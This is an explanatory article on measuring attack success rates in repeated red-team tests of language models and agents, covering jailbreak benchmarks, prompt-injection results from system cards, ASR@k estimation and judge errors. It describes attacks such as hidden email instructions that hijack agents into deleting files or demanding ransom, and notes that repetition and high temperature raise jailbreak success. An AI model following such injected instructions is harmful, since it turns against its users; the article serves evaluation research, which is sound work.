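# Measuring attack success across repeated red-team runs: vulnerabilities, errors, timeouts and adaptive attackers

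## What happens in a repeated red-team test

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. The term comes from military exercises in which one side, the red team, plays the enemy. Red teams for AI try to make a language model, or a product built on one, do something its developer has ruled out, such as leaking private data or misusing a tool. For a long time this work mainly produced examples. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), testers now routinely report an attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of attacks that worked, and use it to argue that one system is safer than another or that a fix helped.

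A language model can refuse a request and then comply with the identical request a minute later, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether an attack works. Testers therefore repeat the attack many times and count the successes. The meaning of that count depends on exactly what they repeated and how they handled attempts that broke down partway through.

### One attempt, from goal to verdict

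Every test has three roles. The target is the AI system under test, including any filters and tools around the model. The attacker is the person, script or model that writes the attacks, and the judge is the person, rule or model that decides from the target's response whether an attack succeeded. One model can fill all three roles. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge.

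Strands Agents' *Writing custom cases*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, recommends planting a unique string in the target's instructions. As a harmless example, suppose the target is a customer-service agent whose instructions contain such a string and an order to keep it secret, and the attacker's goal is to make the string appear in a reply. The attacker sends a first message and the target refuses. The attacker reads the refusal, tries a different message, and continues until the string appears, the attacker gives up or the conversation reaches its turn limit. The test software then passes the transcript to the judge, which here can be one line of code that searches the replies for the string.

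Few goals can be checked this clearly. If the goal is to obtain harmful advice, the judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful and whether it is advice at all. Testers often use a second model as the judge and have it return a score. In the Strands Agents toolkit, the score runs from 0 to 1, and by default 0.3 or higher counts as a success. In the sample output in Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, an attack scoring 0.30 counts as a success and one scoring 0.20 does not. The toolkit also computes a score during the conversation, but only to control when the attacker stops, and the judge decides at the end whether the attack succeeded.

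A goal is one specific bad outcome that the attacker tries to cause. An attempt is one try at one goal, and it may take several conversation turns. A run is one complete pass through the test's list of goals. An attempt is a breach if the judge decides that it reached its goal. It is defended if the attacker carried it out and the judge decides that it did not reach the goal.

The remaining attempts have no verdict because an error or a timeout ended them before they showed whether the target would have resisted the attack. The target's server may have crashed, or the judge may have returned nothing usable. Sometimes the attacker is itself a safety-trained model and refuses to attack. Strands Agents counts this refusal as an error too, unless the messages already sent had produced a breach. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leaves attempts that fail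 with an error unscored by default, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, but a tester can choose to score them.

Other tools and papers use different terms for these things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a single test a "task" and each try at it a "trial". Inspect calls tests "samples" and repeats them over several "epochs", as UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) treats "attempts" and "epochs" as synonyms. Strands Agents calls tests "cases" and pairs each case with each attack strategy, so three cases and two strategies make six "attacks".

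The open-source language model scanner garak uses "attempt" differently. Its reference page, *attempt*, defines the term as one prompt together with every answer the model generated to it, so a single garak attempt can contain many attempts in the sense defined above. Garak calculates failure rates from individual outputs. In a sample scan from 2023 in garak's *Reading the results*, 17 of 20 outputs passed a keyword check, for a failure rate of 15%. All 20 of the same outputs passed a second keyword check.

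PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit from Microsoft, gives each attack an "objective" and records the outcome as success, failure or undetermined. The outcome is undetermined by default, so an attack that nobody scored is not counted as a failure. DefectDojo's *PyRIT*, a guide to importing these results into a tracker for security findings, lists a fourth outcome, "error", for attacks that a rate limit or timeout cut short. DefectDojo does not import failures, because a refusal is a passed test. This suits a list of problems to fix, but you can't compute a success rate from that list because it leaves out the defended attempts.

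### Four kinds of repetition

"We ran each attack ten times" can describe several different experiments, and each lets a different source of chance show.

The simplest way to repeat a red-team test is to send the target exactly the same attack again. Doing this with a saved attack is called a frozen replay. A language model picks each next word at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how far it strays from the most likely choice. Repeating a fixed attack reveals the effect of that randomness. Freenor and colleagues generated 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to measure its success rate. Many of the rates were close to zero, while a smaller group of attacks succeeded much more often. A single try can't reliably separate weak attacks from strong ones, because a weak attack sometimes succeeds and a strong one sometimes fails.

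Repeating a request can raise the success rate a lot, even without a clever attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model. In the main benchmark, none of the 50 had succeeded under any of the three judges used. The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of a common program for running models, and counted a request as successful if at least one answer succeeded. The success rate rose to 50% under a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and to 100% under a judge that only looked for stock phrases of refusal. The 100% figure deserves little trust, because some answers were incoherent or off topic and the second judge counts such answers as successes if they contain no refusal phrase.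 Such answers are unlikely to explain the rise from zero to 50%, since the first judge scored the content of the answers.

When the judge is a language model, it adds its own randomness, and resending the attack mixes this with the target's randomness. A tester can isolate the judge's randomness by judging the same response repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives an example with ten responses, of which seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline. The judge calls each borderline response harmful half the time, so one pass of judging can give a success rate of 100% and the next 70% for the same responses. In the paper's experiments, the share of attack prompts counted as successful fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when the researchers required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to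 zero, so they attribute all of it to the judge's randomness.

A second kind of repetition restarts the whole scenario. This matters most for agents, which work through many steps with files, websites and other software, because their surroundings also introduce chance variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or unstable outside services, rate limits, plugin errors and the test software's own rules for retries and timeouts as sources. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the combined effect by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings.

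Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not eliminate the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to details such as rounding in the arithmetic and how servers batch requests. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then went on to different solutions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes the lesson as "One run is one draw." These tests measured ability, with no attacker present. But an agent under attack depends on the same kinds of servers and tools, so there is little reason to expect its results to vary less, and the attacker's choices are a further source of variation.

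The third kind tests those choices by restarting the attacker's search. Many automated attacks try one candidate wording after another and keep whatever works. The candidates depend on a seed, the number that starts the random generator, so a new seed changes the search. Monteuuis and colleagues ran their attacks from five seeds. For most combinations of attack, target and judge, the success rate varied by no more than 20 percentage points across seeds, but for one group it varied by 50. These spreads are rough because the comparison used only ten prompts, so a single changed result moved the rate by ten points. A frozen replay cannot reveal this variation because it begins after the search has finished.

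How many searches the attacker gets also matters. In the main benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request made five separate searches per goal, and against one model it beat a rival that had a single try by 32 points. The researchers then cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the rival five tries. The rewriting attack now trailed by 50 points. Since they changed the number of searches and the number of allowed responses together, the experiment cannot tell which of the two did more. (An attacker that carries lessons from one run into the next is a different matter again.)

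The fourth kind repeats the test after the target has changed, for example because the developer has rewritten its instructions or added a filter. It aims to detect a difference, but results can also differ by chance. Anthropic describes "regression" tests, which check that an agent still handles everything it used to handle and should pass nearly every time. Strands Agents advises red teams to keep the cases that breached and rerun them after the fix. It treats a case that changes from breach to defended as verification that the fix worked.

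When an attack rarely succeeded before a fix, a single change from breached to defended is weak evidence that the fix worked. Suppose the attack reaches its goal one time in five and the fix does nothing. A single retest will still be defended four times in five, and five independent retests will all be defended about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). To tell whether a retest supports the fix, the tester needs to know how often the attack worked before, which requires repetition of the first three kinds on the old version.

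### An example with 100 attempts

In a hypothetical test, a red team plans to try 20 goals once in each of 5 runs, for a total of 100 attempts. The target stays the same throughout, and the attacker starts each run afresh.

| Goal | Attempts | Breaches | Defended | Timeouts | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
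| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 to 10, together | 20 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 11 to 20, together | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | 70 | 8 | 10 |

Goals 7 to 10 each had two defended attempts, two timeouts and one error. The target defended against all five attempts at each of goals 11 to 20. Of the ten errors, six were failures of the target's API (the connection through which the test software reaches it), three were failures of the judge, and one occurred when the attacker model returned a refusal instead of an attack.

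The attack success rate depends on what the red team counts. Twelve of the 100 attempts were breaches, which gives 12%, but 18 attempts ended without a verdict, and dividing by all 100 counts them as failed attacks. Dividing by the 82 attempts that did receive a verdict gives 14.6%. The red team could also count goals, and since the attacker reached 6 of the 20 at least once, that rate is 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates for jailbreaks, attacks meant to get a model past its own refusals, are usually of this last kind, even though the term sounds like a share of attacks.

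All three calculations are correct, and the software does not determine which one to report. UK AISI's Inspect can combine repeated scores in several ways within one log, and it lets the tester choose which figure appears at the top. Besides the six breached goals, the 30% figure depends on counting goals 7 to 10 as having held, although each had only two verdicts, compared with five for each of goals 11 to 20.

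## What an attack success rate over several runs measures

If a weakness shows in 5% of attempts and each run tests it once, it has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent runs. A red team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Red teams therefore pool runs by adding up the verdicts from all of them and computing one rate from the total. The pooled rate is also steadier, because a single lucky or unlucky attempt changes it less.

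Rare weaknesses matter because an attacker can often try again with almost no extra effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report on tests of the model Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction for AI agents that summarize people's inboxes. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people. If each agent independently follows the instruction 0.1% of the time, the attacker will hijack one agent on average and has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one.

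Pooling makes sense only if the runs tested the same thing. If the developer adds a filter after the third of five runs, the pooled rate averages over two different targets and doesn't describe either one. The rate also depends on which attacks were tried. In a competition held by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models (Dziemian, 2026). The published rate for each model pools all the attempts against it, so it reflects what the contestants chose to try as well as how well the model resisted. It is not the chance that some other attacker's next attempt will work.

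### Three rates from the same attempts

The per-attempt rate is the number of breaches divided by the number of attempts. It estimates what share of attacks like those in the test would work. This is the figure to use when an attacker gets one try at each target, or when estimating how many breaches a given volume of attacks would cause.

ASR@k is the share of goals that the attacker breaches at least once within k attempts. It fits a persistent attacker who needs only one success and can make k attempts. The value of k should come from the situation under study. A small k suits a service that locks an account after three suspicious requests, while k can be in the thousands for someone attacking a downloaded model on their own computer.

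A third measure is the share of goals for which all k attempts succeed. It identifies exploits that work reliably, which matters to an attacker who must avoid even one failure, for example because it would alert the victim.

With k = 1 the three measures are the same, and they separate quickly as k grows. An attack that works half the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 99.9% of the time, and will succeed in all ten only 0.1% of the time. The hypothetical test with 20 goals and 100 attempts gives these values for k = 2:

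| Measure | Question | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Per-attempt rate, averaged over goals | How often does a typical attempt work? | 14% |
| ASR@2 | How many goals can an attacker reach in two tries? | 23% |
| Breached both times | How many goals can an attacker reach twice in a row? | 5% |

The 14% is slightly lower than the pooled 14.6% because pooling gives more weight to goals with more verdicts, whereas averaging over goals weights each goal equally.

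### From one attempt to k attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The target holds against one attempt with probability 1 − p. It holds against two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and against k with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one breach is whatever remains:

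1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has probability p = 0.05 of causing a breach on each of k = 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chance of a breach on every run is p^k.

Putting a pooled rate into this formula can overstate the risk from a more persistent attacker. In the hypothetical test, the pooled rate is 14.6%, so the formula predicts that the attacker will breach 11 of the 20 goals (55%) within five attempts, but the attacker breached only 6 (30%).

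Missing verdicts explain part of the gap, because seven goals had fewer than five verdicts. Using each goal's actual number of verdicts in the formula lowers the prediction to 47%, or about nine goals, which is still well above six.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in difficulty. The formula requires the same p for every goal, but the attacker reached goal 1 in four of five attempts and never reached goals 11 to 20. More attempts at goal 1 add little because the attacker has already reached it, and more attempts at a very hard goal achieve nothing. Suppose a test has two goals, one that the attacker reaches on every attempt and one that it never reaches. The pooled rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that the attacker will reach 75% of the goals within two attempts and 97% within five. The true figure is 50% however many attempts the attacker makes.

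When goals differ in difficulty, the formula can overstate ASR@k but not understate it, provided that attempts at each goal are independent and p is the average breach rate across goals. In the hypothetical test, applying the formula to each goal with its own breach rate and then averaging the results gives 28% for five attempts. This check is partly circular, because the rates come from the same attempts, but it confirms that the overestimate came from treating all the goals as equally hard.

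The attempts may also not be independent. If the test software stores the target's first answer and returns it for every repeat of the same request, 20 identical attempts give no more information than one. An attacker that learns from its failures makes the formula wrong in the other direction, because its later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

### Estimating ASR@k from finished attempts

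A red team that has already tried each goal several times can estimate ASR@k directly, without assuming that all goals are equally hard. Take a goal with n verdicts, of which c are breaches, and imagine picking k of those n attempts at random. The number of possible picks is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only defended attempts. The chance that a random pick contains at least one breach is therefore:

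1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate for the whole test is the average of this value over all goals. Researchers who test coding models use the same calculation for "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k generated programs works.

Goal 3 in the hypothetical test had five verdicts and two breaches. There are ten ways to pick two of its five attempts, and three of them contain no breach, so its value for k = 2 is 70%. The other goals work the same way:

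| Goals | Verdicts (n) | Breaches (c) | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 70% |
| 4 to 6, each | 3 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 7 to 10, each | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 to 20, each | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over 20 goals | | | 14% | 23% |

A shortcut is to compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k for each goal, but the result is too low on average. For goal 3 it gives 64% instead of 70%. The shortcut amounts to picking attempts with replacement, so it can pick the same defended attempt twice, whereas a real attacker would make two separate attempts.

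The estimate for the hypothetical test stops at k = 2 because goals 7 to 10 have only two verdicts each, and k = 3 requires at least three per goal. Dropping those four goals would allow k = 3, but it would also raise ASR@2 from 23% to 29% with no change in the target, because the attacker never breached any of the four. A red team that wants to report ASR@10 for its full list of goals needs at least ten verdicts on every goal, and should plan spare attempts to replace any that end without a verdict.

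The red team can still use the 30% figure if they label it as the share of goals breached within five planned attempts, some of which never finished. Finishing those attempts could only have added breaches, so five completed attempts per goal would have shown a rate of at least 30%.

For "breached every time", the estimate for each goal is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible picks of k attempts that contain only breaches. With k = 2, this is 60% for goal 1, 30% for goal 2, 10% for goal 3 and zero for the rest, which averages to the 5% given earlier. Both estimates treat a goal's attempts as interchangeable, so they are wrong for an attacker that improved between attempts. A random pick mixes that attacker's early attempts with its late ones.

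### Stopping at the first breach

Many red teams stop attacking a goal once they have breached it. This saves money and does no harm if the aim is a list of weaknesses to fix, but it distorts the per-attempt rate.

Suppose each attempt on a goal has a 10% chance of success, and the attacker keeps trying each goal until an attempt succeeds. If each goal's rate is calculated as one success divided by the number of attempts, the average over goals is about 26%, instead of the true 10%.

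The excess comes from goals where the attack happens to succeed early. The attack succeeds on the first attempt for 10% of goals, which enter the average as 100%. It succeeds on the second attempt for another 9%, which enter as 50%, and on the third for 8.1%, which enter as 33%. Those three groups contribute 17 percentage points to the average. No goal can enter as less than zero, so the goals that take longer can't offset this. The exact average is p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, and for p = 0.1 this is 0.256. The estimator from the previous section has the same bias here, because at k = 1 it equals c/n.

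Dividing all breaches by all attempts gives the correct 10% in this example, but only because the goals are equally hard. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half the goals and a 5% chance on the other half, and that the attacker stops at the first breach or after ten attempts. The average per-attempt rate over the goals is 27.5%, but dividing total breaches by total attempts gives about 14%, because the attacker makes an average of two attempts on each easy goal and about eight on each hard one. Early stopping can therefore make the rate too high or too low, depending on how the team calculates it.

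A red team that stops attacking a goal after the first breach can still report ASR@k for every k up to its attempt limit. ASR@5, for example, is the share of goals breached within five attempts, so further attempts on a breached goal don't change it. If the team also wants a per-attempt success rate or the share of goals breached on every attempt, it has to fix the number of attempts in advance and carry them all out.

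### A comparison of 392 tries with one

Published studies sometimes compare one of these measures with another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues of a new jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG. Both were tested on Llama 2-13B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their new method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

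The researchers generated one answer per harmful request with GCG and 392 with their own method. For GCG, they ran a 500-step search and generated the answer from the final result. For their own method, they sampled eight answers under each of 49 configurations, which are settings that control how the model picks its words. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. The 0.31 for GCG is therefore an ASR@1. The 0.89 for their own method is close to an ASR@392, because the rate was only modestly higher when Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge choose among the answers directly.

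A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 could therefore arise even if a single try with the new method were much less likely to succeed than a single try with GCG, so the comparison can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 candidates from its 500 steps succeeded.

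They then tested whether the configurations themselves had made the model more vulnerable. For each of the same 100 requests, they sampled 49 answers under each of the 49 configurations and under two temperatures higher than any Huang and colleagues had tried. On the 13B model, the one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

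Both results can hold because the average doesn't show how success was spread across the requests, and that spread changed. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more requests went from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance adds up over 49 tries. For example, the one-try rate is 20% whether a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, or every request succeeds a fifth of the time. The 49-try rate is still 20% in the first case but almost 100% in the second. Unequal difficulty across requests is also why the pooled formula failed.

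Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high rates came from combining many tries with settings that make the output more random, not from the settings alone. On the smaller 7B model, however, the one-try rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings seem to have had some effect of their own.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They counted a method as successful on a request if at least one of about 50 tries worked, but they gave the baseline, which was the original request with no jailbreak, only one try. The baseline's success rate on Llama 2-7B-Chat was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries as well, sending the same 160 requests unmodified at a temperature of 2.0, the rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6.

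The 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to mostly agree but didn't test this. They also found that some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers, so a target does nothing wrong by answering them. Still, Nguyen and colleagues, using different requests and a different judge, also found that repetition alone can raise a success rate, in their case from zero to 50%. A paper that reports at least one success in k tries for a new attack should report the same figure for the plain request. Otherwise readers can't tell how much of the result is due to the attack.

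Such mismatches are hard to spot because papers use the same name for different measures. Chu and colleagues count a request as a "Top-1" success if at least one of the attacks tried on it worked. Yu and colleagues, who introduced the GPTFuzzer method, use "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best attack template over all requests. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the requests, the rate is 100% by Chu's definition and 10% by Yu's. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Other researchers can rarely fix this afterwards unless the original team saved the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the saved data wasn't detailed enough.

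Not every red-team exercise needs a success rate. As the same paper points out, red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" that shows a flaw exists or turns up failures nobody had thought of, and one well-documented breach is enough for that. Dziemian's claim that no model in the Gray Swan competition was immune, for example, rests on at least one success against each of the 13 models and would hold whatever the overall success rates were. The number of attempts becomes essential when someone uses the results to say that one system is safer than another.

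### How developers report the number of attempts

An early official example of testing with repeated attempts is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI staff planted malicious instructions in the data used by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how often the agent carried out five unwanted tasks. These ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and rose to 80% when staff tried each attack 25 times.

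If every case had been equally hard, a 57% chance per attempt would have meant near-certain success after 25 attempts. The actual rate was 80%, so the attack failed every time in about a fifth of the cases. CAISI also found that the rates for individual tasks changed significantly with repetition. It recommends looking at each task separately, because an average gives a harmless email and a stolen set of files the same weight.

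Anthropic now publishes prompt injection success rates for several values of k, the number of attempts. Some come from a Gray Swan benchmark that reuses attacks that worked in Gray Swan's competitions. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that an attacker succeeded against the model 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, so an attacker with one try at the OpenAI model succeeded more often than an attacker with 15 tries at Opus 5. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public connections, which may have had some.

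Such figures let us check the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k against real tests. The table adds results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and others from the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1.

| Target | One attempt | k | Formula | Reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
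| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July card | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September card | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September card | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row but the last, and for Opus 4.5 the error grows from about 5 points at ten attempts to 36 points at 100. Extrapolating from that model's one-attempt rate would suggest that an attacker with 100 attempts was almost certain to succeed, but more than a third of such attacks failed. The one-attempt rate of 4.7% also understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

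The formula works for Fable 5.1 because breaches were so rare that the attacker hardly ever reached the same goal twice. Anthropic gives the one-attempt rate as 0.1%, but it also reports counts that come to five breaches in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%. The formula would give 1.5% if we used the rounded 0.1%. With so few breaches, one more or one fewer would change the rate by a fifth.

The two rows for Opus 5 show how much the figure depends on the test. Between July and September, Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and the model's 15-attempt rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The tested system also changed, because the September tests had active filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content that could pass a request to an older Claude model. Both cards are accurate, but comparing the July figure for Opus 5 with the September figure for Fable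 5.1 would understate how much better the newer model did. Anthropic has since released another version, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

For attacks on agents that write code or operate a computer, the cards give both the share of successful attempts and the share of scenarios breached at least once. The attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts per scenario. In the July coding test, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 with extended thinking, its mode for longer reasoning, succeeded, and 13 of 40 scenarios were breached. If the scenarios were equally hard and the breaches fell among them by chance, the formula would predict 27 breached scenarios. The breaches were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios, which the developer can see only by using both numbers.

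The two shares can rank models differently. In the September computer-use test, Fable 5.1 had two breaches in 2,800 attempts and Opus 5 had five, so Fable 5.1 did better by attempts. But its two breaches were in two different scenarios, while all five of Opus 5's were in one, so Fable 5.1 did worse by scenarios. Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as noise, and a difference of one scenario deserves no more weight.

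When k is very large, the success rate over k attempts no longer separates strong targets from weak ones. In September, Anthropic also reported results from a more heavily trained version of Shade in the coding test. Without the filters against prompt injection, this version succeeded in 91% of attempts on Opus 5 and 19% on Claude Sonnet 5, both with extended thinking. It succeeded at least once in 40 of 40 scenarios on Opus 5 and 36 of 40 on Sonnet 5. Someone who saw only the scenario counts would think the models about equally weak, although an attacker with one try would do far better against Opus 5.

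The kind of task can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A later VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.8 said that other developers' cards lacked such a breakdown by environment. In Anthropic's two cards, the figures by number of attempts for OpenAI's and Google's models come from Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September version, the lowest attack success rate for another developer's model was 9.2% within 15 attempts, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

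## From flagged responses to distinct vulnerabilities

The success rates in the previous section depend on the judge always being right, and they include every breach separately even when many have the same cause. Red-team reports often mix up counts of flagged responses, confirmed breaches and distinct vulnerabilities. A flagged response is one that the judge marked as a success for the attacker. A confirmed breach is a flagged response that also passed a stricter check, such as a human review of the transcript or an automated check of what the target's tools did. A distinct vulnerability is one underlying weakness in the target, however many breaches it produced.

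A report of 1,000 successful attacks may leave a developer with only two problems to fix. For example, the judge may have been wrong about 400 of the attacks, and the other 600 may all exploit the same two weaknesses.

### How judge errors change the success rate

A judge can miss a real success, and it can flag an attack that failed. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. If the true success rate is a, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a tester should expect to measure as:

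E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the false alarms. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the measured rate equals a.

They apply the formula to two equally safe targets. Half of all attacks truly succeed against each target, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected measured success rates are still different, at 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on the two targets. The published figures imply that it flags 90% of real successes and 30% of failed attacks on the first, and 76% and 16% on the second. Someone comparing 0.60 with 0.46 would wrongly conclude that the second target is safer, and checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

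Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often flagged a safe type of answer typical of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The type of attack can also matter. Some attacks add gibberish to the request, which may lead the target to answer with invented material that common judges mistake for compliance.

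False alarms distort the ASR most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of successes and 2% of failures. The expected measured ASR is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. About 69% of the flagged responses are false alarms, because there are 99 failed attempts for every success. Anthropic now reports one-attempt rates below 1% for some of its models, and rates that low are informative only if the judge's false positive rate is much lower still.

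A team that knows its judge's error rates can turn the formula around:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both targets above. To learn the error rates, people have to label a separate sample of responses by hand for each target and each type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each target.

### False alarms over many attempts

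Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely to inflate ASR@k, because a single flagged response among k attempts counts the goal as breached. Suppose the target never does anything wrong, but the judge mistakenly flags 1% of its responses. The chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts at a goal is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The red team would report that it had breached 63% of its goals, the same figure as with a perfect judge and a target that fails 1% of the time.

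This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they are, requiring two flags instead of one lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, and the share of goals wrongly counted as breached within 100 attempts from 63% to 1%. But a judge that always misreads a certain kind of answer will misread it again, so the team needs a different kind of check to catch those mistakes.

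An automated attacker that uses the judge's score to decide which wording to keep may settle on wordings that fool the judge without getting anything harmful from the target. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate judge for the final result where possible, and they acknowledge that two of their eight attacks used the same model that later judged them.

### The same attacks under different judges

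Nguyen and colleagues tested those eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests per model, and compared three judges. The first was a keyword check that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, which had the strictest criteria, was a Qwen3 model that scored whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

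The judges disagreed most about the attack that translates the request into a low-resource language (one with little training text). It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to the keyword check, 94 (62.7%) according to the classifier and 4 (2.7%) according to the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third.

The answers themselves explain much of the gap. In 31 of 50 answers from one target, the model only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, so it passes the keyword check even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

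The Qwen3 judge was not always stricter than the classifier. The DeepInception attack had no successes under the classifier but 56 out of 150 (37.3%) under the Qwen3 judge. No single correction factor could therefore convert one judge's results into another's.

For the earlier experiment with 100 answers to each unchanged request, the classifier gave a success rate of 80%, compared with 100% for the keyword check and 50% for the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the answers and found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests. This check was informal and subjective, but it mostly agreed with the Qwen3 judge. It suggests that about half of the keyword check's successes were false alarms, but that the effect of repetition was real.

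Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, looked for the same problem in garak, the open-source scanner. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They labeled each response twice, once with garak's own judges, most of which use fixed rules such as keyword lists, and once with a language model given general instructions for recognizing a successful attack. The two labels differed for more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and for more than half of responses in six.

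In the worst category, the two judges disagreed 97% of the time. Random error can't explain this, because two judges that flipped coins would disagree only half the time. The judges must have been applying nearly opposite definitions of success. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, since a general instruction may miss what a specialized category is meant to detect.

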